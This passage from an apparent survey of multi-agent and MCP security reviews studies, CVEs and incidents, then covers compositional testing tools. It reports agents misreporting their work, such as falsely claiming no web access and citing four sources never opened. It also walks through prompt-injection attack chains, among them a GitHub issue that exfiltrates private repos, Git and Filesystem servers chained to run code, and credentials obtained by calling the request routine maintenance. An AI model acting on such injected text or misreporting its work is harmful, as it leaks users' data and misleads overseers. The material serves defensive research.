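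The study found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its usual browser tool was off, although it could have used the command line. A false report like this could spread to the whole group, after which no agent tried again. In another case, a lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Some agents noticed a contradiction but did nothing about it. One shopping agent read that an item would be back in 18 days, then saw a warehouse list with units available, but still gave up on the purchase.

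Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system without built-in checks is only as reliable as its least reliable member. This is probably too optimistic for a chain of agents. If three agents are right 95%, 95% and 80% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chain is right only 72% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80). Real errors aren't independent, especially when all the agents use the same model, but shared blind spots also make agents less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

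Much of the tagging in this study was automatic, so it could have missed some checks. Each company's models also ran in different surrounding software, or harness: Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore make claims only about which failures occur, not about their general rates. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same weakness in a smaller experiment, on a pipeline that estimated probabilities. The later stages committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

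A test of the final output can miss these problems. In one negotiation between two agents, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But their messages showed that the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential findings about the cause of the dispute, and that agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

### Private fields in messages between agents

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports a controlled study of that kind of disclosure. An agent read a customer record through MCP, then decided whether to send a message to a remote agent through A2A or stop. The record contained six sensitive values, including a name, an email address and a credential. A fixed policy prohibited the agent from sending confidential, internal or sensitive content without explicit permission from the user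 or the task.

Mahapatra tested three versions of each of ten records, which differed only in the first line. It was a confidentiality notice, a line stating "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", or missing. Each version ran four times on each of four models, for 480 trials, and a trial counted as a leak when any of the six values appeared word for word in the outgoing message.

| Model | Leaks with confidential label | Leaks with no label | Leaks with public label |
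|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The public label increased leaks in three of the four models, and in all ten records for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of Claude's increase came from sending messages more often, because every message it sent contained at least one of the values. GPT-5.6 Luna sent messages in 38 of the 40 confidential trials without copying any of the values.

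Sharing a record marked as public can be reasonable, but here the permission came from the record itself, which also contained a credential and an internal note. Anyone who can edit the first line of such a record may be able to change what an agent sends to another company, though Mahapatra didn't test this as an attack.

The study has two null results. It couldn't show whether a confidentiality label helps, because the models leaked almost nothing even without one. In an earlier experiment, the remote agent falsely claimed that an action already had approval and told the model to carry it out. No model asked for a tool that would change anything in 319 usable trials, but none did in the harmless control trials either, so Mahapatra doesn't count this as evidence of resistance. The false claim did affect Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95% of the control trials but in only 25% of the trials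 with the claim. In the others it ran a read-only check.

These results come from one artificial setup with ten invented records, and the exact-match test would miss a paraphrase. The study also didn't include a version in which the same data left by a route other than A2A. It therefore shows a leak in a system that combines the two protocols, but not that the combination caused it.

### Bugs in the frameworks

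Some weaknesses are ordinary bugs in framework code. In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers disclosed one (CVE-2025-68664) in the functions that convert data for storage. The functions did not neutralise a marker that LangChain uses for its own objects, so data from an untrusted source could be loaded as a trusted object and expose secrets such as API keys. An attacker could use prompt injection to get a model to include the marker in its output. A related flaw in LangGraph's checkpoint library (CVE-2025-64439) could let an attacker's code run when a saved state was loaded.

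When CrewAI's tool for running code couldn't reach Docker, the software that isolates the code from the rest of the computer, it fell back to a weaker sandbox that code could escape (CVE-2026-2275).

Developers can fix bugs like these by installing a newer version or changing a setting, and a scanner that lists outdated packages can find many of them. The attack on AutoGen by Triedman and colleagues didn't need such a bug. The file agent read the file, the orchestrator responded to an error, and the code-running agent ran code, as each was designed to do. A fully patched AutoGen system could have the same weakness if its developer connects the agents the same way.

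The two kinds of fault can also make each other worse. The CrewAI flaw is much more dangerous if the workflow allows a stranger's text to reach the agent that runs code. A developer who assesses the flaw from its description alone may underestimate it.

### Can splitting the work improve safety?

Several agents with narrow permissions may be safer than one agent with all of them. In the three-agent assistant, the web page never enters the context of the agent that can read files. An attacker has to write text that still works after the researcher reports it and the planner rewords it, which may be harder than steering a single model directly. Naik and colleagues point out that the agents below an orchestrator have no information about one another, which limits what a compromised one can do. Their attack got around this by going through the orchestrator, which has information about all of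 them.

Protecting individual agents does stop some attacks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the system from the social security experiment with CaMeL on every agent, the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials can't rule out a fairly high success rate, but the way CaMeL works is a better reason for confidence. The attack required the database agent to add a query on the private table after reading the hostile text, which CaMeL prevents. The attack on the notification agent worked because it only needed the text to arrive as part of a task.

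Splitting work among several agents doesn't necessarily make a system less useful. Average task success was 71.0% on the original AgentDojo and 71.7% on the version with several agents. That comparison covers only harmless tasks, so it doesn't show whether splitting the work by itself makes attacks less successful. Testing that would require giving a single agent and a team the same tools, tasks and attacks, and letting the attacker adapt the attack text to each design.

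An additional agent that checks the others is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the others may not consult it or may ignore its advice. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents with a full directory of their peers often contacted none of them unless the task named something a peer had. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that agents consulting a stronger model often ignored its input on software tasks, though much less often on a customer-service benchmark. A checker is therefore more useful if the workflow always runs it and stops when the checker refuses approval.

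The risk depends largely on what agents are allowed to pass to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the model planning the next agent's actions never read the values. With this separation, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't give this guarantee to a team that handles untrusted data.

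A simpler version of the same idea would work for the price comparison. The researcher could return only a number, a currency and a unit, and ordinary code could reject anything else. The researcher could then no longer pass on a request for an email from the supplier's page, because the request wouldn't fit any of the fields. But the page could still list a false price, and the researcher could still enter the wrong unit.

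## What has gone wrong in real deployments?

Attackers have stolen data through MCP servers, and at least one company may have accidentally exposed some customers' data to other customers. In the best-documented of these incidents, the fault was in a single component. The documented failures caused by combining components are all researchers' demonstrations, though the researchers used real products in fairly ordinary configurations.

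The table classifies seven of the best-documented cases. "Single" means a test of one component could have found the fault. "Composition" means the harm needed several parts that each worked as intended. "Both" means one component had a fault that another made more harmful or easier to reach.

| Date | Components | Path of failure | Known harm | Fix or advice | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
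| May 2025 | GitHub's MCP server, Claude Desktop, Claude 4 Opus | A public issue leads the agent to copy private data into a public pull request | None outside the test account | One repository per session, narrower tokens | Composition; demonstration |
| May–June 2025 | Asana's MCP server | A bug lets users see other customers' data | Possible exposure for about 1,000 customers | Asana took the server offline and corrected the code | Single; accident |
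| July 2025 | Supabase's MCP server, Cursor, a privileged database role | A support ticket leads the agent to copy private data into the ticket | None reported | Read-only mode, no production data | Composition; demonstration |
| September 2025 | `postmark-mcp` package | A new version secretly copies every email to its developer | Stolen emails, number unknown | Users must uninstall it | Single; real attack |
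| January 2026 | Anthropic's Git server, alone and with its Filesystem server | Missing checks expose and overwrite files; with a file-writing tool, an attacker can run code | None reported | Anthropic removed one tool and corrected others | Both; demonstration |
| October 2026 | Linked agents, with tools from Google and Rapid7 | One agent passes a hostile instruction to another as a task | None reported | Google and Rapid7 corrected their tools | Both; demonstration |
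| November 2026 | Mittwald's MCP server | A flaw exposes customers' session tokens | 56 compromised customer projects | Narrower tokens, logging, review before launch | Single, on current evidence; real attack |

### Leaks without a faulty server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) showed how a stranger could get data out of private code repositories through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers used an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so they filed one containing instructions for an AI agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a public pull request (a proposed code change). The leak included the account owner's salary and plan to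 move to South America.

Invariant Labs attributes the leak to the design of the whole agent system, not to a flaw in the server's code, and argues that GitHub can't fix it with a server patch. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that there was no obvious fix. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

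Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session, and it sells software that enforces such rules. This limit would have prevented the leak, but it would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories. A narrower access token would also have prevented it. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) traces the leak to a token with overly broad permissions combined with untrusted text in the model's context. The user chooses that token, so neither GitHub's tests of its server nor Anthropic's tests of its model would show how much a given agent can access.

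A similar case involved Supabase, which provides databases for application developers. In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis connected its MCP server to Cursor. In their scenario, a developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read private data and write it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the agent used a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules about which rows each user may see. A single server therefore supplied all three parts of his condition for data theft.

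Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that there has been no reported case of a customer losing data this way. The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It also tried classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

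Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket. But the private rows would still enter the model's context, so an agent with another tool that can send data out could still leak them. Supabase mainly advises keeping agents away from production data. That would work, but the company acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database and develop directly on the production one.

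### Faults in one server

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could show users data from other organisations. The bug was apparently there from the start, according to UpGuard (2025), so the exposure may have lasted about five weeks. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the affected data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected.

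UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another customer's data. But Asana evidently couldn't rule out either, because it asked customers to review what they had retrieved through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. The server stayed offline from 5 to 17 June, and Asana didn't explain the coding error in its incident report, as Lyons reported for The Register. The table's classification therefore relies on Asana's statement that the bug was in its own code. If that is correct, a test with two customer accounts could have found the bug without a model or a second server.

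The `postmark-mcp` case was deliberate theft. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. A developer with no connection to it published an MCP server under its name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. The security company Koi found the line and contacted the developer, who gave no explanation but deleted the package from npm. The deletion didn't remove copies that users had already installed.

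Postmark confirms that the package impersonated it and stole emails, but the number of victims is unknown. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week with 20% in active use. Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* reports only 1,643 downloads in total, some of which were probably of the earlier, harmless versions, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

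The theft required neither prompt injection nor a second server. Someone could catch the change only by inspecting the new version or noticing the extra recipient in the outgoing emails. Comparing tool descriptions would have missed it because only the code changed, and a safety test of the previous version would have missed it too.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. On 7 November 2026, the company disclosed that an attacker had compromised 56 customer projects and gone undetected for eight days (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*). The attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, according to David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*. A session token shows that a user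 has already logged in, so whoever holds it doesn't need the password.

It's unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. If it was in a library, other servers might share it. Mittwald suspects that the attacker used AI tools because some steps were only seconds apart, but conventional scripts can also work that fast. In the attack as described, the MCP server was another way into customers' accounts, and the attacker didn't need to mislead anyone's AI assistant to use it.

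### Bugs that get worse in combination

Anthropic's Git server lets an agent use Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the server. It ignored the setting that should have limited it to one repository. It could also turn any folder into a repository and then read the files there into the model's context. Its tool for comparing versions accepted extra options, one of which could overwrite other files. An attacker could exploit these flaws by placing text where the agent would read it, such as a project's introductory page.

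By itself, the Git server could expose files to the model or destroy them, but it had no direct way to send them to an attacker. The flaws became much more serious when it ran beside Anthropic's Filesystem server. Git can run commands that it finds in a repository's configuration. Neither server alone let an attacker exploit this, but with both connected, injected text could lead the agent to create a repository through the Git server, write the attacker's commands into its configuration through the Filesystem server, and then use the Git server to make Git run them.

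Many code editors have their own file-writing tools, which could replace the Filesystem server, so a user could be at risk without installing a second server. The file server in the two-server assistant wouldn't have been enough to create this risk, because it can only read files.

Cyata first reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked as merely informative the next day. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report, which added the overwriting flaw and the way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case later that month, accepted it in September and had committed a fix by 17 December. The Hacker News (2026) lists the flaw in the repository limit as fixed in version 2025.12.18.

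Anthropic removed the tool that created repositories. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an official record of this flaw, rates its severity as medium and describes only what the Git server could do. A developer who read only this description wouldn't learn that the flaw could let an attacker run code when a file-writing tool was also connected. Cyata still advises users to check which MCP servers run together.

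An attacker may also reach a flaw through another agent. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), published in October by the Russian technology site iXBT, describes demonstrations by the independent security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin. They involved systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government, among others. As in the handoff attacks on AutoGen and CrewAI, one agent passed a hostile instruction to another, which acted on it. In some cases this made a server contact services inside a private network that the attacker couldn't reach directly.

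At least some of the software was also faulty. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects to internal addresses without checking them properly, a flaw that scored 8 out of 10 for severity. Google now blocks unsafe addresses, but that doesn't stop one agent from trusting another's instructions. Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7, and the company corrected it in September. Mohiuddin calls his method "protocol pivoting", while Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection, and both descriptions seem reasonable.

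### Agent incidents outside MCP

An attack on METR, which evaluates AI models, exploited both a software fault and an agent's access to a credential. In March 2026 a METR researcher ran agents on a publicly reachable cloud machine with a Google login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the login check failed silently and left the system open for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, then used the key for three weeks.

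The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, although METR had received the credits for free. METR's researchers use models heavily, so the theft was hard to distinguish from normal work. The case didn't involve MCP, so it isn't in the table, but it resembles the cases marked "both" because the broken login let the attacker in and the agent's access to the key made the break-in much more costly.

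METR also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another. This happened during an evaluation, not in an MCP deployment, so it doesn't show how often production systems fail. It does suggest that developers should check that agents are isolated once the system is assembled.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes the most quoted scan of exposed MCP servers, from July 2025. The security company Knostic searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, using more than 100 filters, and identified 1,862 servers. The team then requested a list of tools from 119 of them, and all 119 returned one without requiring credentials. The team didn't call any of the tools, so it didn't learn whether the servers would return private data.

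This result can't show what share of MCP servers lack a login, because the team looked specifically for servers that answered anonymous requests. News reports have also overstated it. In January 2026, Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* called the scan recent and said that all 1,862 servers required no authentication, although Knostic had verified only 119 by hand.

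Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They started with 28,715 possible servers from two search engines and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that wasn't an MCP server. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, which is the figure Shaikh and Montaruli cited.

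Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one login flaw in each. They could fully test only these 119 out of 2,428, so the results may not be typical.

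Other scans produced different totals. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the cyber-risk company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorisation in December 2025. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys began collecting the data only on 24 April, so most of the increase probably came from better coverage rather than new servers.

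About 90 of the services Censys found advertised tools with names like `run_command`. Censys didn't call these tools, and an alarming tool list can be misleading. One server appeared to expose a company's production database settings and many API keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy for attackers or a fabricated test.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* is more informative about possible harm because Wiz, a cloud security company, did call some of the servers' tools. About 70% of the exposed servers it studied listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, 42% returned real data, and 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Wiz avoided tools that could change or delete data, and it doesn't say how many servers the percentages are based on.

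In one case, Wiz found an agent with command-line access behind the server, and the model's judgment was the only access control. The agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but supplied them when Wiz described the request as routine maintenance.

Wiz also reports that nearly all the exposed servers used the original 2024 version of MCP, which had no authentication, whereas Censys found that 89% used the March 2025 version. Under both versions, servers normally accepted the version that the client proposed if they supported it. Each company's figure may therefore mostly reflect the version its scanner proposed.

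These scans find missing logins, which are faults in a single component. They can't show which other servers a user has connected to the same host. They would also miss the file server in the two-server assistant, because it runs on the user's own computer.

### What the record can show

Four of the seven cases in the table involve a composition failure, and two of those also involve ordinary bugs. All four are demonstrations with no known victims. The two cases with confirmed harm, `postmark-mcp` and Mittwald, each apparently came from a fault in a single server. The seven cases are well documented but aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common composition failures are.

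Security companies such as Invariant Labs, Koi, Cyata and Wiz have good reason to publish demonstrations, because they sell products that address the problems they describe. Lists of incidents often mix these demonstrations with actual attacks. Of the nine "breaches" in Maheshwar's timeline, seven are flaws or attacks that researchers found, and only the Asana and `postmark-mcp` entries arose in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database includes Invariant Labs' article on GitHub as a report. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Supabase data leak" as a real-world incident, although Supabase said that no customer leak had been reported.

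Vulnerability databases have the opposite bias, because they mostly record faults in individual products. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* counts more than 30 published vulnerabilities in MCP software in the first 60 days of 2026. Of the 30 it analyses, 13 let unchecked input reach a command line or code interpreter, and six were in development and management tools. A database entry usually names a product and the versions that contain the flaw. The GitHub leak did not come from a faulty version, so a similar leak at a company might never appear in these databases.

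Victims may also fail to notice a composition failure. Wiz points out that a malicious call to an exposed server looks nearly identical to a legitimate one and causes no failed logins. The same is true of the attack on the two-server assistant, which consists of three ordinary calls. To detect the theft, someone would have to compare those calls with what the user asked for, or look closely at the last address.

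Asana and Mittwald hold other companies' data, so they had strong reasons to tell their customers about their incidents. A developer whose agent leaked a private repository might revoke the token and tell nobody. The lack of confirmed losses from composition failures could mean that attackers rarely exploit them, or that victims rarely trace or report them. The public record isn't good enough to tell which.

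## How can a combination be tested before deployment, and what have such tests found?

Composition failures rarely show up in incident records, so developers have to look for them in the assembled system before release. They can check the workflow graph without running it, use a model checker to search a simplified description of the system for harmful sequences, or run the real system in staged trials. The largest study so far used a model checker and found ways to break 30 of 43 security requirements at the points where agent protocols meet. This shows that the protocols allow such failures, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail.

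### What a compositional test consists of

A compositional test checks whether a safety property holds for the assembled system. It needs the system itself, a property of the whole, an account of what might go wrong (an adversary or fault model), and a way to decide whether the system passed. For the two-server assistant, these could be:

- The system is the host, the model and both servers, in the versions and with the approval settings that users will get.
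- The property is that text from the project folder reaches only people the user has chosen.
- The adversary controls the supplier's web page, but not the host, the model or either server.
- To decide the result, testers put a unique string in `suppliers.txt` and record every address that `fetch` requests. The assistant fails if the string appears in any of them.

If a test includes no adversary, the assistant could compare prices a thousand times and pass, because ordinary supplier pages contain no hostile instructions. How the test checks for a leak matters just as much. A search for an exact string would miss notes that the model had paraphrased or encoded. It would also miss a leak like the one Ayush Paul demonstrated, in which the choice of links spelled out a name letter by letter.

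A stricter test would run the assistant on two versions of the notes that differ only in the confidential discount, then compare the addresses it requests. If the requests depend on the discount, whoever receives them can learn something about it, however the model encoded it. This is a practical test for noninterference, a property from earlier security research. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers would need to compare many runs of each version.

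| Test | What it examines | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of a server | One server's code, with chosen inputs | `read_file` refuses paths outside the folder | What the host does with the file's text |
| Server scan | Code, settings and tool descriptions | No known flaw or suspicious wording | What a harmless server can do beside others |
| Test of the model alone | The model's replies to prepared prompts | The model seldom follows those injected instructions | What damage one failure could do |
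| Compositional test | All the parts together | The notes stay private under the stated attack | Other attacks, properties and versions |

Some of the attack benchmarks described earlier have all four parts, but they test systems that researchers assembled. Developers who use a different host, servers or approval settings still have to test their own combination.

### Choosing the property

Researchers have published lists of properties that developers can start from. Allegrini and colleagues define 16 for the host agent, which receives the user's request and assigns the work, and 14 for the life of each sub-task. They write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The first one is:

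```text
AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H)
```

`AG` means "in every state of every possible run", and `AF` means "eventually, whatever happens". The formula therefore requires that every user request eventually gets a response. Another property requires each sub-task to wait until the sub-tasks it depends on have finished. In a financial planner, for example, this would stop one agent from investing money before another had calculated the risk.

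Most of these properties describe orderly execution, and an attack can satisfy them. When a web page leads the two-server assistant to send out the user's notes, every call gets a reply and both servers may have passed their validation. The most relevant host property allows the host to invoke a sub-task only if its plan already includes it. This would block the extra `fetch` call if the host wrote its plan before reading the page and never changed it. But the host in this framework can adjust its plans, so hostile text could get the call added to the plan first. None of the 16 host properties limits what data a request may contain.

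*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes 11 principles that focus more on security, including identity, consent, audit records and the revocation of credentials. One requires that an agent delegate only capabilities it already has. This rules out one way of gaining authority, but it doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem in the three-agent assistant, because the researcher there passes on text rather than capabilities.

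The audit principle is also weak, because it requires only that there be at least as many audit records as messages. A log with one line for each tool call would pass, even if nothing in it connected the file read to the web page that prompted it.

The last principle, composition safety, requires that properties that hold for each protocol also hold when the protocols share infrastructure. A tester still has to choose those properties, and to do so must know what the particular system must never do.

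### Checking the workflow graph

A static check examines a system's structure without running it. Agentproof, a program by Xavier and colleagues, converts framework code into a graph and looks for problems such as steps with no way forward, loops with no exit, and undeclared tools. It can also check whether steps follow rules about their order.

Suppose a developer builds a file-cleaning workflow with the rule that human review must precede deletion:

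```text
start → list_files → router → human_review → delete_file → end
                     router → delete_file   (temporary files only)
```

Agentproof checks the rule by removing every human-review node from the graph and searching for a route from the start to `delete_file`. Here the shortcut for temporary files still provides one, so the check fails and Agentproof reports the route. If the developer deletes the shortcut, no route remains and the check passes.

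The search covers every route in the graph, including those that trial runs rarely take. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random runs for each of their workflows, and the static analysis found one missing review step that those runs did not reveal.

But passing the check only establishes that every route to a deletion has a review node somewhere on it, which is less than the rule seems to require. If the workflow loops back after each deletion to delete the next file, one review could cover a hundred deletions. And if the step from review to deletion is unconditional, the workflow deletes the file even when the reviewer refuses.

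Developers can also easily write the wrong rule. In Agentproof's small language for rules about time, a developer might write `delete_file -> F human_review`. The `F` means "in the future", so this rule requires a review after the deletion. One of the paper's example policies, on approval for software deployments, has the same form and would accept approval after the deployment. Xavier and colleagues define the deletion rule as violated only when a second deletion comes before any review, so a single deletion that nobody ever reviews would pass.

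Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, six in LangGraph and four each in CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Five had structural defects, including a brainstorming workflow that could never finish, and ten had no human review. These numbers can't show how common such defects are, because the researchers deliberately included typical mistakes. Some of the ten workflows without human review did low-risk work that may not need it.

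The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and none of the 18 workflows had more than 12. Developers could therefore run Agentproof after every code change.

The result depends on an accurate graph. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises a human-review node by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a node called `manager_approval` as a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, a node called `humanize_text` would presumably count as a human review, so a workflow without any real review could pass. Xavier and colleagues tested the conversion to a graph on 27 small examples with stand-ins for the framework code, and haven't measured how well it works on real projects.

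A graph check of the two-server assistant is useful only if the developer has fixed the order of the steps. The check can then confirm that no route leads from `read_file` back to `fetch`, so the notes can't be sent out through `fetch` as long as the code follows the graph. If one model chooses tools in a loop, the check can only confirm that every order is possible. Xavier and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their checks.

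### From a specification clause to a counterexample

A model checker works on a description of a system as a set of states and permitted steps. It searches the reachable states for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that leads to that state. Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread, a framework that produces such descriptions from agent protocol specifications and tests the counterexamples on real software.

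Researchers first collect the specification and related documents by hand. Software then helps extract each clause that affects safety or behaviour, along with its source and strength ("must", "should", "may" or not specified). MCP yielded 37 clauses. None states whether text from a web page may lead the host to open a local file, so AgentThread records this as not specified.

The framework next turns the clauses into structured records. The record for opening a file lists the host as the actor, the model's context and the available tools as dependencies, and `local_file_read := TRUE` as the effect. A compiler translates the records into TLA+, a formal language for describing systems, and a model checker called TLC searches the resulting specification.

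In a simplified version for the two-server assistant, the rule might be that once web text is in the context, file text must not leave without the user's approval. TLC would find this counterexample:

| Step | Web text in context | File text in context | File text sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | No |
| `fetch` the supplier's page | Yes | No | No |
| `read_file` | Yes | Yes | No |
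| `fetch` an address that contains the notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last state breaks the rule. If the developer changes the description so that `fetch` requires approval whenever file text is in the context, no sequence leads to an unapproved leak, and the rule holds. This helps only if the real host enforces the same condition.

TLC doesn't run a language model. Instead, AgentThread's descriptions assume that hostile text can lead to any step the protocol permits. A counterexample therefore shows that no rule prevents the attack, not that a particular model would carry it out. The advantage over testing with a fixed set of hostile texts is that the result doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the page or which model the host uses.

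AgentThread then tries to repeat the counterexample on real software. Hand-written adapters convert each step into calls to an SDK or a server, and AgentThread checks the rule again after every step. If it can't run the sequence, the researchers inspect the source code for the missing safeguard and record this as weaker evidence.

AgentThread studies a combination by joining the descriptions of two protocols and adding a "bridge", which represents the host or other software that carries information between them. Each bridge has a list of rights, such as reading files or using the network, so a counterexample also shows which right made the failure possible.

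### What AgentThread found

Zheng and colleagues studied five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. They had 11 checks for each protocol, or 55 in total. Of these, 35 produced specification-level findings, 10 passed, and the other 10 either didn't apply or weren't run. No protocol passed every check that applied to it.

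Most of the 35 findings are missed recommendations or matters that a specification doesn't cover. A2A, for instance, has no rule that stops an agent from delegating more authority than it received. The rest are violations of a specification, a term Zheng and colleagues use only for cases that break a "must". For example, MCP servers must sanitise tool output, but five test injections passed through the SDK unchanged.

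The researchers ran 80 implementation tests. Of these, 64 covered the five protocols' SDKs one at a time, seven covered three of the official MCP reference servers, and nine covered combinations. The number of findings these tests confirmed is uncertain because the reported counts differ. The main results table lists 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed by the tests and 23 as resting on the specification alone. However, the test summary marks 20 checks as failing in both the specification and the software, including six for the Agent Client Protocol, for which the main table lists no confirmed findings.

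The model checker TLC found counterexamples to 30 of the 43 security obligations defined for combinations. These obligations are requirements that should still hold where two protocols or two systems meet.

| Combination | Obligations | Counterexamples | Implementation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| Chained MCP servers | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | None |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | None |
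| Linked A2A systems | 4 | 2 | None |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | None |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 9 |

When a system combines MCP and A2A, an MCP tool result goes to a program that coordinates A2A agents. Hostile text in the result can lead the coordinator to give an agent more authority than it was originally granted, and neither protocol's audit records cover the whole sequence. The attack needs both MCP's unsanitised text and A2A's missing limit on delegation, and checking either protocol alone reveals only one of these flaws.

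ANP has the strongest built-in security of the five, with verified identities and end-to-end encryption, but the two combinations that include it each failed three of their four obligations. Verifying an agent's identity doesn't make its messages safe, since the agent may be passing on text from an attacker.

The ratio of 30 to 43 depends heavily on which obligations the researchers included. Thirty-one of the 43 concern whether a combination opens a route for an attack. The other 12 concern whether the bridge avoids specific faults of its own, such as reporting a login that never happened.

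AgentRFC was an earlier version of the same project. In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang reported 33 specification-level findings, 42 implementation tests, and violations of 20 out of 21 composition rules in five combined models. The violation rate fell from 95% in AgentRFC to 70% in AgentThread, but this probably doesn't mean that the protocols became safer. For chained MCP servers, AgentRFC found violations of all five rules, and AgentThread found violations of five out of seven. If all 12 obligations about the bridge's own faults passed, then 30 of the 31 about attack routes failed.

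Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was supposed to provide each safeguard and whether the SDK enforced it. Their 35 responsibility records (the match with the 35 findings is a coincidence) cover four of the protocols and contain 32 gaps. In 18 of the gaps, the specification assigns a duty to someone, but the SDK provides no way to enforce it. Only one security control, ANP's identity check, had both an owner and enforcement.

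No protocol makes anyone responsible for the bridge. AgentThread's record of the safeguard missing in the attack Snyk demonstrated therefore lists no owner and no enforcement in the SDK.

### How far the results reach

AgentThread searches only small systems. Its MCP description has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and each search stops after 12 operations. Any counterexample found within these limits is a valid sequence in the model, but a rule that holds for 12 operations might fail at the thirteenth or with one more agent.

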